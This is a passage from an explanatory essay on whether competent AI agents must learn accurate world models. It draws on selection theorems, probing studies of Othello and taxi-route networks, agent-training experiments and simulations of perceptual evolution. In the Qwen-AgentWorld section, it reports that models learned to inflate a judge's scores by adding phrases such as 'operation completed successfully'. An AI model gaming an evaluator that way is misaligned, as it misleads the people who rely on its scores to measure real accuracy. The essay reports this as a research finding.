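The causal theorem requires low regret under every mixture of local interventions, and these mixtures reveal the probabilities. Suppose that when a company's website is slow, the cause is usually a slow database. A model sees that the website is slow and must decide whether to send a technician to the database. Sending one is worthwhile only if the database is more than 75 per cent likely to be slow. The model should normally send one, because the chance is 90 per cent, but not if an engineer always slows the website on purpose, because the chance is then 50 per cent.

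If the engineer does this in a random share of all hours, the right decision changes when that share reaches 23 per cent. A model that wrongly estimated the normal chance at 80 per cent would change its decision at 9 per cent. It would still pass a test that covered only the two extremes, because its decisions are wrong only when the share is between 9 and 23 per cent. A model that treated the website as slowing the database would send a technician every time and so fail even that test. A few well-chosen changes can therefore show the direction of causation while leaving its strength uncertain.

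ARC-AGI-3 also differs from the theorem's setting because its games respond to the player's actions, which the proof doesn't allow. Each new game has its own objects and rules, and Richens and Everitt note that replacing the set of variables is not naturally an intervention. A new level is closer to an intervention because it changes part of a game the player already knows. The designers also check that replaying a recorded sequence of moves gives the same result, so the games mostly test whether an agent knows what will happen, rather than how likely each outcome is.

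Success on a sample still supports a claim about average performance. An agent can score 100 per cent only by completing every level, and the private set on which ARC Prize tests frontier models has 55 games. If those games are a random sample of the games the designers might produce, one can be 95 per cent confident that GPT-6.2 Astra in its adapter would fail to complete no more than about 5 per cent of further games like them. Such a system can reliably build a working model of an unfamiliar game while playing it, which models could hardly do in March. The 5 per cent figure doesn't apply to settings where events happen without waiting for the player, chance matters, or a wrong experiment does lasting damage.

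A closer test of the theorem would start with a game that the system had already mastered. The tester would change one rule, tell the system about the change, and record its first choice before it could experiment. The tester would then repeat this with a rule that applies only some of the time, varying how often it applies to find where the system's choices switch. The proof uses those switching points to reconstruct causes and probabilities. The tester would have to choose decisions that don't affect whatever determines their success.

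## How accurate language models' world models turn out to be

If a language model is competent at enough deep goals in one environment, the theorems imply that its choices contain an accurate model of that environment. The proof by Richens and colleagues recovers transition probabilities from an agent's choices among goals, so only choices test their theorem directly. Nearly all the published evidence, however, comes from reading the state of the world from a network's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text) or from checking whether its predictions all fit one consistent world. Much of it concerns small networks that learned only to continue sequences.

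### Board positions in a network's activations

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained networks, now known as Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games, without giving them the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to work out the contents of each square from a network's activations. The probe succeeded. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match it.

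The editing matters because a probe alone can mislead. Vafa and colleagues point out that activations may contain several descriptions of the state, and that a probe can't show which of them the network uses.

A board position describes only the current state of the game, but a network that tracks the board throughout a game must apply Othello's fixed rules in some form. The network still provides little evidence about the theorem, because nobody trained it to achieve a goal. One version learned from championship games, whose players were trying to win, and another from synthetic games, but both were trained only to predict the next move.

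### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Making legal moves is weak evidence that a model has a world model. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use this example to argue for testing longer sequences. Their compression test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Their distinction test checks whether, when two histories lead to different states, the model accepts the continuations that distinguish those states.

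They applied the tests to networks trained to predict taxi routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. All three gave legal routes for 96 to 99 per cent of new trips, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

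The networks did much worse on compression, where a perfect score is 1. They also did poorly with detours, in which the researchers replaced some of a network's turns with other legal ones. The shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent when the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns at random. The table shows the results for replacing 75 per cent. Its last column comes from a 2026 reanalysis of the same networks.

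| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes with 75% random detours | Intersections that a probe reliably identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 74% | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the routes of the network trained on random walks. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so they concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

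Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion by examining the random-walk network's activations. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell with at least 90 per cent accuracy that the taxi was there. With a probe fitted on other intersections, they could also predict where a legal turn would lead in 89 per cent of cases. In 200 test scenes, they edited the activations to move the taxi to an intersection next to its destination. The network then chose the correct final turn 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent after edits towards random intersections. This is good evidence that the network has an accurate map and uses it.

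Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network fails because it loses track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation, and the signal for the true position weakens late in a long ride when the destination is still far away, which almost never happened in training. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger. This mistake often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. When they strengthened the correct signal throughout the ride, success in their detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so their explanation may be incomplete.

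Only the random-walk network did better in the reanalysis. The networks trained on shortest routes had poor maps by this measure too, even though a simpler probe in the 2024 study had identified the current intersection correctly in more than 90 per cent of examples. This may be partly because an average over examples gives most weight to busy intersections. The training objective also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports a compression score of 0.71 for a network trained to predict both the next turn and its own next internal state.

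A network that generates taxi routes is closer to the theorem's agent than Othello-GPT is, because each prompt states a goal and there are thousands of possible destinations. If a network gave the shortest route between every pair of intersections, anyone could recover nearly the whole map by asking for routes between neighbouring intersections, since each answer would name the street joining them. But the shortest-route network was less reliable than that. When Beckmann and colleagues sampled new trips and drew each turn from the network's own probabilities, 28 per cent of its rides included an illegal turn. Its poor map is consistent with the theorem because its competence was too narrow.

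Vafa and colleagues also tested the two Othello networks. The championship network usually failed to recognize when two openings led to the same board, and it broke down as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves. The network trained on synthetic games passed both tests. The researchers also tested general language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but its compression score was only 0.21 because it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but its results show that a model can reliably solve a kind of puzzle without consistently tracking the puzzle's possible states.

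### Orbits without gravity

A system can also predict well from knowledge that has little other use. Kepler could predict where planets would go from the shapes of their orbits, but working out the forces on them required Newton's laws. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newtonian mechanics. They trained it on simulated solar systems, and it predicted trajectories accurately even in systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples giving the gravitational force at each point of an orbit. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, these few examples should have been enough for it to predict the forces.

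The network predicted the forces badly. When the researchers fitted a formula to its predictions, they got a law of gravity that made no physical sense and changed with each sample of solar systems. They say the network learned separate rules of thumb for each task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to how the network received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. The best linear fit to its internal codes explained 86 per cent of the variation in true position, which is too crude for computing a force that depends on distance. In experiments with simple waves, they found that doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good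 spatial map.

They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the training histories so that small errors wouldn't build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian forces. A network given a long stretch of an orbit can continue the curve, but one given only the last few positions has to compute how the planet is accelerating.

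The result shows that accurate prediction in one format needn't produce knowledge that transfers to other questions. It also fits the view that models learn only the distinctions their tasks reward, since the original training task never required the force. It doesn't test the theorem about many goals, because the network took no actions and its only task was to continue a sequence.

### Choices among goals

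No published study appears to have recovered transition probabilities from a language model's choices among goals. The closest work is *World Models in Pieces*, which did this for planning programs in grid worlds with 20 states. Its procedure first checks the agent's choices against each transition's true probability, or a good estimate of it, and certifies only the transitions where the two agree closely enough.

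In a larger maze with 625 states, the researchers placed a key and a door on certified transitions, and the agent found near-optimal routes to both. When they placed a pen and paper on uncertified transitions, the agent often got stuck in loops. They make no claim about what the agent knows about the uncertified transitions, because bad behaviour there could come from a poor world model or poor planning.

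Another difficulty is that a language model usually chooses at random. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which sets out open problems for mathematicians, includes a version of this difficulty for the causal theorem. The theorem's proof assumes that an experimenter can get unlimited exact answers about the agent's policy. Nobody has worked out how quickly the method degrades when the experimenter has only a sample of the agent's choices.

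Only about 150 questions could be enough to estimate one transition probability. If a model picks the better of two alternatives 70 per cent of the time, the majority of 25 answers will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Locating the switching threshold takes six goals when each has 50 attempts, and each goal would need 25 questions. The majority would be less reliable close to the threshold, where the alternatives are nearly equal, but mistakes there would shift the estimate only slightly. The experimenter would also need an environment with known probabilities that the model had learned through training or experience and couldn't read in the prompt.

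### Prediction before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may make a model better at tasks without improving its world model, which predicts the results of actions. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, compared the two abilities in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household with six kinds of chore. Reinforcement learning on the chores raised the success rate of an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters from 17.7 to 78.3 per cent. But on 512 unseen transitions, the trained model was more uncertain about the next observation than the original model.

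The trained agent also visited fewer distinct states per task, about 8, down from 15, because it had learned to finish the household chores in fewer steps. An agent that follows a few efficient routes gets little practice at predicting what happens elsewhere.

When Xu and colleagues rewarded the model first for predicting observations and then for completing chores, it completed the chores 84.4 per cent of the time and kept most of its improvement in prediction. So training on chores doesn't always destroy this skill. These measurements are limited because the models had to predict without reasoning first, and the score covered the exact wording of each observation, much of which is irrelevant to any chore. The starting model was also already instruction-tuned, so the comparison doesn't show how instruction tuning changed either ability.

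The higher success rate after training on prediction seems to support the idea that better predictions make better agents. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with controls that most earlier work lacked. It used a method from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), which rewards a model when its predicted observation is close in meaning to the real one. One copy of the model was trained on the correct observations. A second was trained on real observations from other moments, so it learned the wrong effects for its actions. A third received rewards decided by a coin toss. The results below are from ALFWorld, where the agent could see a list of allowed actions.

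| Training | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved in 64 attempts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 56.2% | 45.8% |
| Correct observations | 37.3% | 83.9% | 57.0% |
| Mismatched observations | 34.6% | 83.2% | 27.3% |
| Random rewards | 30.4% | 87.2% | 52.8% |

The copy trained on mismatched observations predicted much worse than the untrained model but kept 89 per cent of the gain in single-attempt success. Even random rewards produced 73 per cent of the gain. Without the list of allowed actions, both copies succeeded about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the copy trained on correct observations. The improvement must therefore come largely from something other than accurate prediction. Before training, 63 per cent of the model's steps failed to carry out any action, and a quarter repeated an earlier cycle. Every version of the training greatly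 reduced both problems.

The successful agents may still have known something about the household. Che and colleagues tested the model's written predictions, and they had trained one copy to write wrong ones. That copy's choices could have drawn on correct knowledge from pretraining. The theorem concerns the information in an agent's choices, which a test of written predictions may miss. An agent that completes about a third of its chores is also far from broadly competent.

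*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports that a small model solved 25.6 per cent of Sokoban puzzles on one attempt when it planned in writing, and 36.3 per cent when it also predicted the next state. But the version that predicted states had also received an extra stage of training on the environment's transitions. Repeating that stage with mismatched transitions would show how much of the gain came from correct predictions.

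### Qwen-AgentWorld as a simulator and as an agent

*Qwen-AgentWorld* is the largest published attempt to teach a language model to predict the results of actions. Its environments are a command-line terminal, software repositories, web search, external tools such as databases, an Android phone, a web browser and a desktop computer. The Qwen Team represented all of them as text, including the phone and computer screens.

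They trained the models in three stages. First, they continued pretraining on records of interaction, which taught the models how environments respond. The team also included texts on subjects such as law and medicine, because simulating a hospital's computer system takes medical knowledge. Next, supervised tuning on 7,094 examples taught the models to reason before predicting. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded predictions that matched the real response, mostly as judged by another language model. Some models learned to raise their scores by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully", so the team also checked predictions with ordinary programs.

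To measure accuracy, the team gave models 2,170 histories from real environments and asked them to predict the environment's next response. A judge compared each prediction with the real response for format, facts, consistency, realism and completeness, and the team converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Overall | Repositories | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Qwen model, before | 47.7 | 47.6 | 26.0 |
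| Smaller Qwen model, after | 56.4 | 65.6 | 36.7 |
| Larger Qwen model, before | 54.7 | 64.4 | 30.8 |
| Larger Qwen model, after | 58.7 | 68.5 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 66.3 | 37.3 |

The training helped both models, but the larger one scored less than a point higher than GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model. General training had therefore already produced a simulator about as good as the specialized one, though both were far from perfect. The predictions were weakest on facts, and web search was the hardest environment to predict because its results depend on a changing internet.

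The knowledge also transferred between environments. In a separate experiment, the team applied reinforcement learning only to predictions of terminal output. Scores rose by 14.2 points in the terminal, and by 11.5 in repositories, 11.8 in search and 5.0 in external tools.

A simulator can score high on this kind of test without having accurate transition probabilities, because the judge compares one prediction with one real response. Suppose a button opens a door 30 per cent of the time. A simulator that always predicts a closed door will be right 70 per cent of the time, while one that predicts an open door on a random 30 per cent of presses will be right only 58 per cent of the time. The second simulator represents the door more accurately but scores lower. This matters mainly when a command's output is uncertain, as with a download that sometimes fails.

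The Qwen Team then tested whether learning to predict made a model a better agent. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on single predictions, without tool calls, and then gave it agent tasks with no further training.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
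| Claw-Eval (everyday computer work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| BFCL v4 (calling tools) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The model improved on Claw-Eval and BFCL v4 even though its prediction training included neither kind of task. In Terminal-Bench steps where the agent's reasoning included a prediction of what would happen, the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent after the training. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list on a mail server that kept rejecting the list's address. The trained model correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient before looking up where to send the message, so it changed the list of valid recipients. The model without prediction training got the order wrong and ran out of time.

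This example shows an accurate prediction helping an agent, but not how much of the average gain came from such predictions. The agent decided when to make a prediction, so the trained model may have made its predictions in easier situations. The Qwen Team also didn't train a comparison model on mismatched responses. In smaller experiments by Che and colleagues, a model trained that way achieved most of the gain, although those experiments used a weaker model that often failed to produce a usable action.

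Using the simulator to train a separate agent had mixed results. On tool-using tasks, training in ordinary simulation lowered the agent's score on one benchmark from 32.4 to 31.5. When the team gave the simulator details of the hidden state and specified which difficulties to introduce, the score rose to 36.1. A simulator can't predict what a particular database contains without information about it, even if it can predict how databases generally behave.

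### From world models back to competence

By the theorem, competence implies a world model, so a large enough error in the recovered model would show that an agent fails one of the conditions. Suppose an agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, and its choices imply a probability of 0.7 for a transition whose true probability is 0.5. If the environment meets the theorem's assumptions, the error bound allows this error at a depth of 101 only if the agent's maximum failure rate, δ, is at least 0.875. An error of 0.05 would not show that the agent fails a condition, since an agent with a δ of 0.1 could make it at the same depth.

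The error alone wouldn't show which condition had failed. A coding agent might do well on ordinary repairs but badly on the either-or goals that test a particular command. It might be unable to see part of the machine's state, or the machine might change between training and use. In any of these cases, the agent could score well on benchmarks and still model some transitions poorly.

Errors found by other methods support weaker conclusions. Researchers reconstructed an absurd map from the routes of the random-walk taxi network, but the network's activations contained an accurate one. The household agent trained on mismatched observations wrote wrong predictions but may have acted on correct ones. A failed probe is also weak evidence that a network lacks some information, because the network may store it in a form the probe can't read.

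An accurate world model doesn't establish competence either. The random-walk network had learned nearly every intersection and still failed on many detours. An agent also needs to track its position and choose actions that lead to its goal.

An accurate world model also doesn't show that a wide range of goals produced it. Among the taxi networks, training on random walks, whose turns served no purpose, produced the best map, and training on efficient routes produced the worst. The Othello network trained on synthetic games tracked the board more consistently than the one trained on games that people were trying to win. Random sequences reach unusual places and include moves that a sensible driver or player would avoid, so a network trained on them learns more of what can happen. The taxi comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the random walks made up the largest data set. But the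 network trained on routes with altered distances still had a poor map, even though it had the same size and design as the random-walk network and was trained on 1.7 billion tokens.

It is also hard to tell how much of a large language model's accuracy comes from training it to achieve goals. A model may learn what a command returns by reading terminal logs in pretraining, before it has any goals to achieve. *Qwen-AgentWorld* trained its models to predict responses, so their accuracy comes from that objective. To measure the effect of goals, researchers would need to train copies of one model in the same environment, for the same number of steps and with similar coverage of its states, and vary only how many goals each copy had to achieve. They could then estimate the environment's transition probabilities from each copy's choices and compare the errors.

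## Whether many tasks can select for world models as survival does

No one appears to have run that comparison on language models. Cognitive scientists have run a simpler one in simulations of how perception evolves, where they kept the world fixed and varied the number of tasks. A perceptual system sorts the states of the world into a few percepts, such as colours, and the researchers ask whether natural selection favours a sorting that follows the world's own order. Such a sorting is not a world model in the theorems' sense, because it leaves out what follows each action. But it limits what an animal can learn about its actions, because if two states look the same, the animal can't learn from sight alone that they lead to different results.

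### One task favours a useful distortion

In *The interface theory of perception* (2015), Hoffman, Singh and Prakash argue that natural selection tunes perception to what is useful, which rarely matches what is true. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where a blue icon helps someone use a file although nothing inside the computer is blue.

In Hoffman and colleagues' simplest example, an animal looks for a territory with the right amount of some resource, between 0 and 100 units. About 50 units is best, and much less or much more is harmful. The animal sees only four colours. In a truthful scheme, each colour covers a quarter of the scale, in order. Yellow then means 25 to 50 units and green means 50 to 75, but payoffs within each of these ranges vary from almost the highest possible to less than a quarter of it. In what they call an interface scheme, blue marks the best amounts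 and red the worst, so red covers both ends of the scale. An animal with this scheme can't distinguish scarcity from excess, but it can tell which territory to take.

In many simulated contests of this kind, interfaces drove truthful perception to extinction. Truthful perception could survive only when the payoff rose or fell steadily with the amount of the resource.

Hoffman and colleagues also describe a simulation by Justin Mark in which perception evolved. Robots gathered cans from a grid where each square held from 0 to 10 cans. The payoffs for 0 to 10 cans were, in order, 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0. Each robot inherited one of 2,048 possible rules for assigning one of two colours to each number of cans. After 500 generations, all the skilled foragers used one colour for 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans and the other for 2 to 8. If all numbers are equally common, squares with 2 to 8 cans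 are worth 6.6 points on average and the rest 0.5. A truthful rule that splits the scale in the middle gives averages of 4.8 for 0 to 5 cans and 3.8 for 6 to 10, so the colours would hardly help a robot choose.

Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, try to show that this result is general. They count the ways of assigning payoffs to states and calculate the share that preserves the states' order. With 11 states and 11 possible payoffs, the share is about one in 500,000 by their formula, and it approaches zero as the numbers grow. They treat every assignment as equally likely, including those where payoffs jump wildly between neighbouring states, and argue that any other weighting would need a justification.

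A more important assumption is that the organism, its condition and the kind of action are all fixed. In their own example, the value of eucalyptus leaves depends on all three. The leaves feed a hungry koala, offer nothing to a well-fed koala looking for a mate, and poison a hungry person. Yet the koala uses the same eyes whether it is hungry or looking for a mate.

### Many tasks favour the true order

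In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when one perceptual system must serve many tasks. They imagined a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water and whose best food lives in fresh water. If the frog sees only whether a pool suits its eggs, fresh and very salty pools look the same, so it can't tell which ones have its best food.

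They kept Mark's 11 amounts and two colours but gave their agents up to 2,000 payoff functions, each peaking at a random point on the scale. In each of 100 rounds, an agent knew which payoff function applied, worked out which colour was worth more on average, and took a resource of that colour. It could adapt its choice to the task, but it saw the resources the same way in every task. The agents then left offspring in proportion to their total payoff, with a small chance of mutation. Each population had 1,000 agents and evolved for 1,500 generations, and they ran 1,000 populations for each number of tasks.

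| Payoff functions | Populations where truthful perception was the most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

A colouring counted as truthful if it divided the scale at only one point. About 1 per cent of possible colourings meet this condition, so mutation usually worked against them. Fitness was the sum of an agent's payoffs, and no single bad choice was fatal. In this simulation, variety reversed Hoffman's result without any severe penalty for failure.

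Truthful perception also won more often when the tasks differed more. In further runs with just two payoff functions, it won 10 per cent of the time when the functions were nearly identical, 91 per cent when they overlapped by half, and every time when they overlapped by only a tenth. These runs are a weaker test than the figures suggest, because two payoff functions that barely overlap peak in different parts of the scale, and a single cut between the peaks serves both. With two colours, an agent can record only whether there is more or less than some amount, so the simulation couldn't show whether more tasks would preserve finer distinctions.

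Berke and colleagues also expect the result to depend on how much an agent can perceive. An agent with more perceptual dimensions than tasks could use a separate dimension as an interface for each task. A large neural network has room for many specialized representations, so training it on a few dozen tasks might produce a few dozen interfaces. Sharing one accurate representation becomes the better option only when there are more tasks than the network has room to solve separately.

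Hoffman's group doesn't appear to have replied directly. In 2012 Hoffman and Singh saw no principled reason why serving more fitness functions should make perception truthful, but they left the question open until someone modelled it. *Fusions of Consciousness* (2023) repeats the claim that evolutionary mathematics contradicts the idea that perceiving the truth makes an organism fitter. Prakash and colleagues offer a possible answer in their reply to a different objection, where they write that a payoff function close to preserving the world's structure will also be close to preserving countless structures that the world lacks. This is a fair point about one payoff function, but a false structure would have to suit all 2,000 functions at once to compete with the true one.

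Hoffman could also object that the simulation assumes an ordered resource and so can't show that the order is real. The selection theorems have a similar limit, because the experimenter must specify the states before recovering the transitions between them.

### Which distinctions a set of tasks preserves

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth* (2026), gives a general theory of which distinctions survive. An agent sorts a finite number of world states into percepts, and the sorting stays the same for every task. Each task gives every state a payoff, which the agent estimates from the percept. The agent's loss is its average squared error. If two states with probabilities π₁ and π₂ share a percept, this adds

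cost = σ² · π₁π₂ / (π₁ + π₂),

where σ² is the average squared difference between the two states' payoffs across all tasks.

Suppose the frog's pools are fresh, moderately salty or very salty, and equally common. Laying eggs scores 1 in moderately salty water and 0 elsewhere, and feeding scores 1 in fresh water and 0 elsewhere. Let a be the share of the frog's tasks that are feeding tasks. The losses are then as follows.

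| Pools that look the same | Added cost |
|---|---|
| Fresh and very salty | a/6 |
| Moderately and very salty | (1−a)/6 |
| Fresh and moderately salty | 1/6 |
| None | 0 |

If the frog never has to feed, confusing fresh water with very salty water does it no harm. If even some of its tasks are feeding, it needs three percepts, one for each kind of pool, to avoid any loss. A frog with only two percepts does best to specialize in its more common task, so if less than half of its tasks are feeding, it should still see fresh and very salty water as the same, as Hoffman would predict. Additional tasks make perception more truthful only when the agent has room for the extra distinctions or the new tasks matter enough.

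Dalla Riva proves that, with enough percepts, an agent reaches the lowest possible loss only if it assigns different percepts to any two states whose payoffs differ on some share of its tasks. Adding new kinds of task never reduces the number of distinctions the agent needs. Hoffman's result is the special case of a single task, and the theory of language models described earlier applies the same reasoning to next-token prediction.

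Evolution won't necessarily produce the optimal sorting. Dalla Riva's proof of convergence assumes that offspring inherit their parents' sorting with occasional mutations, and that reproduction depends on performance across the tasks. The population then moves towards the best sorting that mutation can reach. It reaches the best sorting overall only if some chain of mutations leads from any sorting to any other, and it gets there faster when that sorting has a large advantage over the others. The proof is for an infinitely large population, which approximates a large finite one over a fixed number of generations. Mutation also keeps producing worse variants. Even with 2,000 tasks, about 16 per cent of the agents in Berke and colleagues' final generations had untruthful perception.

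How much information a percept carries is a poor guide to its value. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) worked through every way of grouping four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. When the task is to name the first digit, grouping the states by that digit provides one bit of information and always gives the right answer. Merging 00 with 10 and keeping the other two states separate provides 1.5 bits on average but gives the right answer only 75 per cent of the time.

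In this small world, two tasks are enough to require an agent to represent the whole state. To name the first digit perfectly in one task and the second digit in the other, it must distinguish all four states. It then has enough information for every other task about those states, such as saying whether the two digits differ, even though that third task played no part in selecting the representation.

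### Storing information before the question is known

John Wentworth's 2021 repair of the good regulator theorem reaches a similar conclusion about memory. The regulator first receives partial evidence about the system's state, which it saw directly in the original theorem. It stores some of this evidence in memory and loses access to the rest. After that, it learns which of many possible games it must play and chooses its response using its memory and the game's rules.

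Suppose someone looks at the morning sky, writes a note and then forgets what the sky looked like. That evening, they are offered a ticket that pays 1 pound if it rains the next day. One kind of sky means a 60 per cent chance of rain and another means 90 per cent. If the ticket always costs 50 pence, buying is right in both cases, so they only need to write "buy". If the price could be anything from 0 to 1 pound, a note that is the same for both skies will lead to a mistake at some prices. At 70 pence, for example, they should buy the ticket only if they saw the second kind of sky.

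Wentworth shows that when the games are varied enough, an optimal regulator must remember the probability of every possible state of the system, given the evidence it saw. The games are varied enough if, for any two different sets of probabilities, some game calls for different responses. If the memory is also as small as possible, it contains only these probabilities. The range of ticket prices serves the same purpose as the thresholds in the either-or goals of Richens and colleagues, since each price tests whether the probability is above or below it.

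A slightly suboptimal regulator can store less information. If both skies are equally common and every price is equally likely, a regulator that treats both skies as a 75 per cent chance of rain loses about a penny per ticket, or 4 per cent of the best possible profit. The repaired theorem also concerns the system's state, so it yields transition probabilities only if some of the games depend on the results of actions.

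Pretraining follows the same order of events. The text comes first, the weights retain part of it, and users later supply prompts that the developers couldn't foresee. But the theorem assumes optimal play in every game, while training optimizes a model only for its training text and tasks. The theorem explains why a system that had to be ready for any task would need a full world model, but it doesn't show that pretraining produces such a system.

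### Having to succeed the first time

Richens and colleagues suggest how the risk of death might have produced world models in animals. According to prominent theories, animals came to plan, imagine and reason about causes because of special circumstances, such as uncertain resources or complex social lives. Richens and colleagues think simple navigation tasks might have been enough. An animal that had to succeed at either-or tasks without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure could kill it, would have to satisfy the regret bound and would therefore have a world model.

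One can make the link between death and the regret bound precise. Suppose an animal faces a series of goals once each, and any failure is fatal. If its results are independent, its chance of surviving the whole series, as a share of the best possible animal's chance, is

(1−δ₁)(1−δ₂)(1−δ₃)…,

with one factor for each goal. This product can't be larger than any of its factors. An animal that survives at least a tenth as often as the best possible one therefore has a δ of at most 0.9 on every goal in the series. If the series includes the either-or goals for a transition with a probability of 0.5, at a depth of 1001, the animal's choices reveal that probability to within 0.071. Survival of this kind imposes a limit on every single goal, which a high average score does not.

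The argument covers only goals that the animal faces, and no animal's life contains hundreds of fatal tests of a single transition. An animal can also succeed the first time at a narrow range of tasks without a world model. Dragonflies must lay their eggs in water, and Hoffman and colleagues describe how they find it by looking for horizontally polarized light. A dragonfly can get this right on its first attempt because it inherits a rule shaped by selection over millions of its ancestors' attempts. The same rule leads dragonflies to lay eggs on oil slicks and shiny tombstones, where the eggs die. Trial and error over generations can produce a trick like this as well as it can produce a world model.

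### Average reward and fatal failure

In the earlier example of 50 tasks, a system with a fatal gap had the same average reward as an evenly competent one. The system with the gap can even score higher. Suppose one policy always succeeds on 99 of 100 tasks and always fails the hundredth, while another succeeds 95 per cent of the time on each. Their average scores are 0.99 and 0.95, but if every task comes up once and any failure is fatal, the first policy never survives and the second survives about 0.6 per cent of the time.

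But few lives contain every possible danger. The table shows each policy's chance of survival if it faces only a random subset of the 100 tasks.

| Different tasks met | Policy with a gap | Even policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 50 | 50% | 8% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.62% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.59% |

The even policy does better only when all 100 tasks are certain to come up. Fatal penalties therefore don't favour spreading competence evenly unless a task that needs the missing skill is almost unavoidable.

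Natural selection also averages over the lives of many animals. If one animal in a hundred meets a certain predator, and animals with some flaw always die when they do, the flaw kills 1 per cent of them in each generation. After 500 generations, the ratio of animals with the flaw to those without it will have fallen to less than a hundredth of its original value. In a large population, selection can remove a weakness that is rarely exposed, but this depends on repetition as well as on the severity of each failure.

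The two policies also show how much theorems about average regret can establish. Suppose each task stands for the either-or goals about one transition, each transition has a probability of 0.5, the goal depth is 101, and success rates are measured as a share of the best possible agent's. The worst-case formula then recovers all 100 transition probabilities from the even policy, with an error of at most 0.073. From the policy with the gap, it recovers 99 of them to within 0.071 and gives no limit on the error for the last. Nayebi's theorem limits the average error in terms of the average regret, which is 0.05 for the even policy and 0.01 for the policy with the gap. It therefore gives a tighter limit for the policy with the gap, but an average can't show which transition is missing or how much harm the gap could do.

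Long tasks make selection by average reward more like selection by survival. Suppose a model always fails one kind of step, which makes up 1 per cent of all steps. If each step were a separate task, the model would lose 1 per cent of the reward. If a task consists of 100 steps and the model can't recover from a failed one, it will fail the 63 per cent of tasks that contain at least one such step. Reinforcement learning therefore penalises this weakness much more on long tasks than on short ones. The penalty is smaller when a coding model can detect its mistake and try something else.

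### Companies and evolution as outer loops

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that comparing an animal's survival with a model's next-token prediction confuses two levels. He describes evolution as an outer loop that optimizes genomes for survival and reproduction. A genome is too small to hold everything an animal needs to know, so evolution produced brains that learn from experience. According to the theory of predictive coding, brains learn largely by predicting the next sensory input and correcting their errors. For a language model, the outer loop is the company designing models for profit, and the inner loop is next-token prediction.

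In both cases, Alexander writes, the inner loop produces a world model, and the resulting thoughts need not include either loop's objective. A person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction, even though evolution shaped the brain that does it. Similarly, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude predicts line breaks by representing positions along helical curves in a six-dimensional space and rotating them, which would be hard to guess from the training objective.

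If Alexander is right about brains, survival selected for animals that could learn a world model by predicting, but didn't itself teach them most of what they know. This weakens the claim that a system must itself be at risk to learn a world model. It doesn't show that every predictor learns as much as an animal does. Evolution also shaped what animals attend to and where they go, and therefore what they have to predict, while a company decides what a language model has to predict by choosing its data and tasks.

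### How severely developers punish failure

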